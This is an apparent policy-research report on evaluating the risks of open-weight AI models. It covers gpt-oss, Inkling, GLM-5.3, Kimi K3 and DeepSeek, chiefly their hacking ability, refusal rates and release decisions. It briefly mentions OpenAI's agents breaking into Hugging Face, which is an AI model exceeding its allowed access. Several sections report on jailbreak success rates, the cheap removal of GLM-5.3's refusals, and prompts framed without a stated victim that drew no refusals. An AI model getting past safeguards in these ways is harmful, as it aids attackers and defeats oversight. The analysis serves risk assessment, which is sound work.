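The margin in biology was thin. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the method and pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert level on every biology test but one, ProtocolQA, out of four. OpenAI was also already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model that roughly matches o3 is far from harmless, and the biology finding depended heavily on ProtocolQA, which is about mistakes in laboratory procedures.

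METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company acted on 11. Of the 17 that came from METR, OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR counts eight, plus one partly addressed. The review improved the study. After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, for example, OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models.

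The recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not whether it scored below OpenAI's own thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. It reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

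### A comparison that expires

By mid-2026, other open-weight models scored well above gpt-oss. OpenAI's model card reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 62.4% on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. The Inkling card lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 88.8% and 80.6%, and Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 are close to it on both. The two companies used different settings, but the gap on software tasks is probably too large for that to explain it.

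Whatever gpt-oss added in 2025, it can add very little now. But the reassuring finding that a modified gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology doesn't show whether a modified V4 Pro would. In cyber, there is direct evidence of change. In OpenAI's study, gpt-oss and o3 scored zero on the simulated networks without hints, whereas GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks in 2026. The scenarios were different, and Irregular's may have been easier in some respects, but the gpt-oss results no longer show how well the best open-weight models can carry out an attack from start to finish.

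Each strong release also makes the marginal test easier for the next developer to pass. If ten successive releases each beat the best open model by two points, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total rises by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Developers can also benefit from someone else's carelessness, because once a dangerous model has been published without testing, a later model of equal ability adds little by this measure.

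### Thinking Machines and Inkling

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines, the American company founded by Mira Murati, published the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains the decision. Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of running and customising it, could make a harmful ability easier to use.

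The company tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge, the ability to apply it in realistic settings, and broader misuse. It also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cyber and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. The company also did a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case, and it mentions versions with their refusals suppressed in the model card. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

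That conclusion is plausible. Inkling scores 87.2% on GPQA Diamond and 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, slightly below V4 Pro on both, so it probably isn't far ahead in biology or hacking. But Thinking Machines describes the results of its dangerous-capability tests without giving scores, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to the other models or how much the fine-tuning raised its abilities. Some details may be too sensitive to publish, but OpenAI did publish its biology scores.

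Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing. The company released that version on 30 July. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in nearly the same words, though the smaller model is arguably the harder case. It scores higher than Inkling on both GPQA Diamond (89.5%) and SWE-Bench Verified (80.2%). More people can also run it, because in compressed form it needs 180 GB of graphics memory, compared with 600 GB for Inkling.

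### How common such tests are

OpenAI and Thinking Machines appear to be unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open weights. It proposes four practices, labelled PE1 to PE4, for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to those risks. It also systematically reviews how developers evaluated models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026. Of 37 model families, one met all four practices and most met none.

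Inkling came out too late for that review. The count is bleak, but it doesn't establish that most developers ignored the risks. Outsiders normally see only what a developer publishes, so a company that tests privately can look the same as one that doesn't test. Even a published test can be hard to judge, since a document may describe it in one sentence without enough detail to show whether it was any good. The count also doesn't show how capable the untested families were, and a missing worst-case test matters much more for a model near the frontier than for a small one well behind it.

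### Could a real adversary do better?

Even a careful worst-case evaluation measures only the most that one team could get out of the model in the time it had. OpenAI's researchers say that their training data was fairly small and covered some skills poorly. Their hacking examples were strong on cryptography but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also used simple tools, although others had improved results by dividing the work among several agents. OpenAI asked METR to recommend only changes that could be made within 14 business days, whereas people who have the weights can keep trying for years, with methods that don't exist yet.

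OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, so an adversary with the assumed budget of millions of dollars could perhaps have paid for a training run of that size. The assumption that the adversary couldn't build such a model therefore depends mainly on expertise and the cost of everything besides the final run.

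A malicious user could also download a version of the model that someone else had paid to retrain, even if they lacked the skill or money to do it themselves. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, and METR did not assess it. It seems one of the likelier ways the estimate could prove too low, because nobody involved in the retraining needs to intend any harm.

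### From a test score to real harm

OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices, but none of the biology tests in the study had novices use the model. They compared the model's answers with those of experts. A model could match experts on these tests and still be little use to a beginner who can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of short factual questions incorrectly. It also can't examine a photograph of a failed experiment, because it handles only text.

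Most of the biology questions were also harmless stand-ins for steps that a malicious person would need to complete. A model that passes them doesn't prove it could help with the whole process. Failure is more informative, at least if the testers have tried hard enough and chosen steps that nobody can skip. OpenAI reasons this way about cyber, saying that success in its simulated networks would not establish High capability, but that poor performance strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself.

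Scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model. gpt-oss-120b fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, whereas R1 has more than five times as many parameters and needs much more hardware. If the two scored equally in biology, the smaller model would still give more people that ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk and that ease of use or a lower error rate might matter too. Thinking Machines was right to consider accessibility separately, though it doesn't say how much weight it gave this factor.

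### How much testing is enough

Many developers can't run a worst-case evaluation on OpenAI's scale, because it needs specialists in each harm, a good training system, human experts to set a baseline and a lot of computing power. If every open-weight release required all of this, small companies and university groups would stop publishing models, including many that pose no serious danger. The problem isn't limited to open weights. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* in connection with the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2025 has placed evaluation duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They want evaluations that give meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden.

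It makes sense to ask for more testing as models become more capable. The Centre for Future Generations recommends a tiered approach, with stricter conditions before the release of more advanced systems. A small model that is less capable than older open-weight models in every area is unlikely to add much risk, so its developer could reasonably do much less testing than OpenAI did. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that might be the best open-weight model in biology or hacking, and its developer can probably afford the testing.

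The gpt-oss study also suggests that a developer with limited money should start by testing the model with its refusals removed and a browser available. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to these two changes. This test is cheaper than building specialist datasets and training on them, and for gpt-oss it would have revealed most of the increase. But this is one model in one subject, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively before the study. A model with less prior training might gain more from specialist training, so the cheaper test could miss more.

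Somebody still has to decide which tier a model belongs in before running the expensive tests, and general benchmarks are the natural choice for this. In biology, they predicted gpt-oss's performance reasonably well. Although OpenAI had removed about half of the data from several biology-related sources used in its early training, the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. But general benchmarks can overestimate a model's cyber ability. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on science questions but fell far behind it on CAISI's hacking challenges. They can also underestimate ability when a developer trains a modest model intensively for one dangerous subject. Such a model needs the fuller test in that subject, however ordinary its general scores are.

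## What outside testers found in the strongest open models of 2026

Most independent evidence about dangerous abilities in the strongest open-weight models of 2026 concerns hacking. It comes mainly from CAISI, its British counterpart the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Anthropic, which competes with the companies whose models it tested. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (April), GLM-5.2 (June), Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (July) and GLM-5.3 (August). Apart from one modified copy of GLM-5.3, the models were tested as released, so the results are lower bounds on what the models can do.

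### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, eight need an expert with ten or more years in the field, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

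The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Months behind |
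|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

UK AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range is right for GLM-5.2 but understates how far V4 Pro lags. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. The narrowing is harder to check than the current gap because the 2025 figure comes from internal tests.

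UK AISI gives less weight to its simulated networks than to its narrow tasks because it has fewer networks. When a model stalls on a network, the testers also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stopped making progress, possibly for either reason.

CAISI used different benchmarks and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. Because the two teams agree, four months is a fairly solid estimate for short, self-contained tasks. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

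The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs, but extra runs help only if one gets past the point where the earlier ones stalled. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. UK AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so real costs may differ.

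The gap matters to UK AISI because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model of the same ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI couldn't tell from its July results how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

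### Kimi K3 on the simulated network

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, but if the average covers the same ten runs, the other nine averaged only about step 15.

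The two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is weak evidence, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step is a better guide to how the models differ. But even a low success rate is a concern when an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 10%, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

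Those repeated attempts would be riskier on a real network. The Last Ones has no defenders watching it and no defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path for the attack and gave the model its first foothold. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and supplies the initial access. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, and the result doesn't measure how often the model would succeed against a bank.

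Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how the model was hosted, so Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from this one benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

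### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company warned that the model was very good at finding flaws and held back the weights for two weeks.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and limited access to it for that reason. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. On the V8 flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari,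 2026). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

Anthropic also ran an internal test of 100 tasks, drawn from open-source projects, that required the model to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four and Mythos Preview on six. Those numbers are small, but GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to be a real improvement over the other open-weight models.

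In a third set of experiments, Anthropic's researchers worked alongside the model. Kumari describes one in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher spent less than an hour on it while the model worked for a day. The researchers reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack, which took 20 minutes of a person's time and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

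These experiments show that GLM-5.3 can do such work, but not how often it succeeds. The specialists guiding it also knew what to aim it at and could recognise a promising result, which made an hour of their guidance more useful than an hour of a beginner's.

Anthropic has reasons to publicise the dangers of a rival's free model. It sells closed models, Tom's Hardware says it is considering a stock-market listing, and it wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3 independently. However, CAISI's findings support its account of GLM-5.3's ability. Kumari reports that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Mythos Preview was between four and five months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out, so CAISI's estimate also implies that the two models are roughly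 equal.

An open model that nearly equals Mythos Preview may still trail Anthropic's newer models. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August on Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%. Nobody had independently verified these results, but Z.ai had little reason to understate its own model, so the gap in attack development is probably real.

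### Why ExploitBench scores from different testers don't match

The 41 V8 flaws come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built at Carnegie Mellon University. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 levels of progress, called capability flags. The lowest involve reaching the faulty code or making the program crash, and the highest is arbitrary code execution.

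Testers can score this in several ways. CAISI reports the percentage of all available flags that a model captures, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits in its figure of 56 in 410. Mythos Preview has at least five published results on the benchmark.

| Source | What it counts | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Flags captured across all 41 flaws | 57.2% |
| The Decoder | Average flags out of 16, with occasional prompts to continue | 9.90 (62%) |
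| The Decoder | Average flags out of 16, without them | 9.55 (60%) |
| Anthropic | Flaws exploited completely, with both versions of the test combined | 21 of 41 (51%) |
| Kumari | Attempts that ended in a complete exploit | 56 of 410 (14%) |

The drop from 51% to 14% doesn't mean that the model got worse, because a flaw counts towards the 21 if the model exploited it even once, whereas the 14% in the last row is the share of all attempts that succeeded. If Anthropic divided its 410 attempts equally among the flaws, each flaw got ten, and the 56 successes could have come from as few as six flaws that the model exploited nearly every time. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could therefore have similar totals but exploit different flaws.

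Mixing the two kinds of score can reverse a ranking. Kimi K3's 32% in the joint government test is much higher than GLM-5.3's 12% in Anthropic's, but it represents about five of 16 flags for each flaw and no completed exploits. A model that completed 12% of its attempts would be expected to complete about five in 41, so Kimi K3's zero is probably due to a real weakness and not just to having fewer attempts.

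Scores can differ even when testers count the same thing. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 flags, or 34%, in the results The Decoder reported, but scored 40.7% in CAISI's test. Mythos Preview scored 62% in the first and 57.2% in the second, so its lead over GPT-5.5 was 27 points in the results The Decoder reported and 17 in CAISI's. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own software, limited each task to 300 messages and switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards. GLM-5.2's score also rose from 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July to 24% in the joint test published two weeks later.

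Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Only comparisons within one tester's results are very informative. The similarity between Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview is therefore not evidence that the two models are nearly level, although Anthropic's test suggests they are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 captured about half as many flags as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 and well under half as many as Mythos Preview.

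### What the models refused

A model that can write exploits may still refuse to. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 requests for hacking help that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and kept the one that worked best. With that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and its answers tended to be less detailed.

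CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages for each, and it never refused. The difference is probably due to how the tasks were presented, since the ExploitBench tasks require a working exploit but don't mention a victim or a crime. Security researchers do the same work to prove that a flaw is serious. A safeguard that relies on users stating bad intentions will mostly miss attackers who don't state theirs.

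Other open-weight models also refused little or nothing. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploit development or simulated attacks in the joint government test. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's narrow tasks, but too rarely and inconsistently to affect the results. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks in Irregular's study.

The non-profit SaferAI got a similar result with GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

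SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 shows why a four-month gap in developers' progress can overstate how long attackers have to wait. CAISI measured the closed models' hacking ability with their system-level safeguards off, and its GLM-5.3 comparison included some American models that only vetted users can get. A criminal can't turn off those safeguards or get those models, so the public version of a stronger closed model may be less useful to them than GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and which doesn't refuse.

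Refusing less is partly a strength, because defenders need the same abilities. After its break-in, Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A better model for defenders doesn't fully remove this difference in speed, since a hospital that learns about a flaw still has to find someone to fix it.

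In its comparisons of refusals, unlike those of ability, CAISI tested the American models with all their public safeguards on and the Chinese ones with only the safeguards in their weights, as they would be if an organisation hosted them itself. The results are a fair comparison of what users of each model would face, but not of how well the companies trained their models to refuse, because some of the American refusals may have come from filters outside the models.

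### The 2025 tests of DeepSeek

CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models the year before. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* points out, so the filter on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results.

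GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious requests are a clear improvement on that result, though a different company trained it and the two tests were not identical. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have made a similar improvement, since FAR.AI's low-skill attackers easily got past V4 Pro's safeguards.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the 2025 evaluation in openly political terms, calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence. This political context gives readers a reason to be careful about what CAISI chooses to test and how it presents the results.

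CAISI's ties to the US government are only a weak reason to doubt its measurements. In its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI (2026) calls the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and says it may resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would probably have left that out. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, reached the same estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

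### How GLM-5.3's safeguards failed and what removing them cost

Fasano and colleagues report that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The model refused when Anthropic's researchers made a harmful hacking request directly, but went along with it 64% of the time under one simple attack and 92% under another. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* explains that the 100% figure comes from a copy whose refusals the researchers had deliberately weakened, not from the released model.

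Anthropic says that none of these attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This claim needs an outside check more than any other in its study, because Anthropic chose the attacks and knows its own defences. Outsiders can't alter Claude's weights, so the comparison with the modified copy is between two ways of distributing a model. Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks, each of which worked on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

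Weakening GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia. OpenAI used roughly a thousand times as much GPU time to train gpt-oss-120b. The released version of GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of harmful requests on standard tests, while the modified copy refused far fewer.

| Safeguard test | Harmful requests refused by the modified copy |
|---|---|
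| JailbreakBench | About 3% |
| HarmBench | About 2% |
| StrongREJECT | 12% |

The modified copy did as well as the original on a test of scientific ability and lost only a few percent on some of the hacking tests. Someone with a few thousand dollars and the right skills could remove nearly all of the model's refusals and keep nearly all of its ability.

Most people wouldn't have to pay the $4,400, because several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, Kumari reports. Running one is a bigger obstacle, since the full model needs an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. People with less hardware could use GLM-5.3-Flash, though Anthropic's modified copy of it refused 14% of the time, compared with an average of 6% for the full model.

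### The shortage of evidence on biology

Much less is public about what these models could contribute to a biological weapon. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models did, with and without a jailbreak, but less often than the other Chinese models. The test recorded whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so it measured willingness rather than ability.

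The Next Web reports, without giving scores, that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 must rest on incomplete data, because SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on that model. The biology estimate may be sounder, but nobody can judge it without the scores.

No tester appears to have published a worst-case evaluation in biology for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a weaker model, is still the most detailed public work of this kind. Government testers may have done more and kept it secret, which would be sensible for some of the details. But developers and buyers have almost no public evidence on whether the best open-weight models have passed a dangerous level of capability in biology.

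### The developers' replies and the search for real attacks

Z.ai has said little about these findings. It didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's test, and it didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would use the delay before release for more security checks and stronger safeguards. KrASIA reports that Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users at first. Moonshot appears not to have replied publicly to the assessment of Kimi K3.

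Warnings about misuse began before GLM-5.3. In June, the Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers expected GLM-5.2 to make automated attacks cheaper and easier, but they were describing a risk rather than attacks that had happened. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to that model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Spanish-language Donweb blog. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

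Lambert has a point against anyone who predicted an immediate wave of attacks. But a month is a short time for criminals to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it. Even after tracing an attack, investigators might not learn which model the attackers used, because a self-hosted model leaves no records with its developer. The lack of known attacks is some evidence that GLM-5.3 hasn't yet changed much for criminals, but only weak evidence about what they will do with it over the next year.

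## Deciding whether and how to publish the weights

A developer that has estimated the worst its model could do can publish the weights at once, publish them after a delay, widen access in stages, publish a smaller or filtered model, or keep the weights closed. It can publish closed weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterward, so if it is unsure how dangerous the model is, it has a reason to start with less access than it hopes to give eventually. That uncertainty doesn't justify waiting forever, because a model that nobody can download doesn't help people who need to run one privately or study its weights.

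### The case for each option

Publishing the weights at once suits a model that adds little to what people can already download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend simplified testing for models well below the frontier, and the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring for models that exceed the best closed ones. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, jointly produced the framework.

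A delay gives the developer time to test the model and everyone else time to prepare for it. The delay's value depends on what they do with the time, and on whether the developer would extend it if the tests went badly.

For a staged release, Thinking Machines suggests monitored access through the developer's own service, early access for vetted defenders, and hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on the developer's machines without receiving the weights. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that expanding access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Another weakness of staged release is that the developer sees only how people behave while being monitored, and someone planning an attack has good reason to wait until the weights are released.

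Publishing a smaller model can reduce risk less than expected. Inkling-Small outscored the full-sized Inkling on science and software tests, and it runs on much less hardware. A developer seeking a safer release should choose the version with weaker dangerous capabilities, which may not be the smaller one.

Keeping the weights closed gives the developer the most control. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* describes Mythos 5 as Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, a version Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Anthropic can cut off a customer who abuses the model. But closed weights don't guarantee safe behaviour, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

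### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai combined several of these options when it released GLM-5.3. The company launched the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered wider access through its own service before releasing the weights.

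Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model during training for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended.

Z.ai told CNA that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so Z.ai's screening and monitoring don't cover copies that other people run. The "trusted access" programme for the most sensitive hacking functions doesn't cover those copies either, because Z.ai can't verify who runs them. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people used and modified the model.

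The Italian IT firm noze says in *GLM-5.3* that the weights were published on 25 August, 11 days after the launch and three days ahead of schedule. IlSoftware.it, in *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026), reports a wait of about two weeks.

The hold also didn't cover the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the Flash weights while those of the full model were still pending. Anthropic's $20 attack showed that Flash is capable enough to be dangerous. By 2 September, Hugging Face had recorded 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model, according to noze. It is hard to see why Flash, the more accessible model, didn't need two weeks of extra checks if the full model did.

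### The licence

Flash has the same MIT licence as R1. The full model has its own licence, which noze describes as almost identical to MIT except for one condition. Companies that offer others access to the model as a service, and whose revenue including affiliates exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works. The condition exempts finished products with the model built in, and services that only relay requests to another host.

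This clause could affect the largest cloud companies, which might otherwise serve the model to millions of people. It does little to prevent misuse, because criminals can ignore a licence and smaller hosts don't need a review. The companies it covers are also among those best equipped to run a model securely, and they could compete with Z.ai's own paid service. Z.ai may have intended the clause to improve security, but a commercial motive would explain it about as well.

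### What outsiders could learn about the decision

Z.ai was quite open about how it measured GLM-5.3's abilities. The model card gives the number of tasks in its hacking tests, the time limits, the software the model ran in and the websites it could reach. Another tester could use these details to repeat much of the work or challenge it.

However, the card gives no results from safety tests and no criteria for publishing the weights. Readers can't tell from it whether Z.ai tested a copy with the refusals removed, or what result would have persuaded the company to keep the weights closed. Z.ai also announced the approximate release date before finishing its assessments, which suggests that it expected the model to pass.

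The two weeks may have improved the safeguards somewhat, but Anthropic's researchers later used simple attacks to get past the refusals and cheaply removed most of them.

### Two weeks and the time it takes to patch

A short hold might still help if defenders could use it to repair their software. Anthropic studied a set of security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser and found a median of 19 days between writing a fix and releasing it to users. At least half of the fixes therefore took longer than Z.ai's planned hold of 14 days, not counting the time needed to find the flaw and write the fix.

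Firefox is close to the best case for getting fixes installed quickly, because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Anthropic says flaws in business software typically take many weeks or months to repair. Z.ai said in August that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Two weeks wouldn't have been nearly enough for everyone using that software to install fixes.

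Z.ai presented the hold as time for its own checks, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a patching period. Defenders also had some warning, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which has roughly the same hacking ability, about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Those 20 weeks fit AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability, and Z.ai's hold made up about a tenth of them. A longer hold would have mattered more, particularly to organisations that had no access to Mythos Preview and could learn what such a model would find only by trying GLM-5.3.

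### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers would have less need for delays if they could build in safeguards that survived modification. The most promising method is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call this the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

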